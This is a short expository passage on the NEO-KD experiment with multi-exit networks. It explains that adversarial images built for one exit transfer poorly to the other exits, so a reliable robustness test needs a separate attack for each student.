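In the *NEO-KD* experiment, images built for one exit fooled the others, on average, less than half as often as the exit they were built for. A developer who tested every student with images built for one would therefore greatly overestimate the others' robustness. Each student needs its own attack, so weight sharing does not reduce the compute needed for a reliable test.
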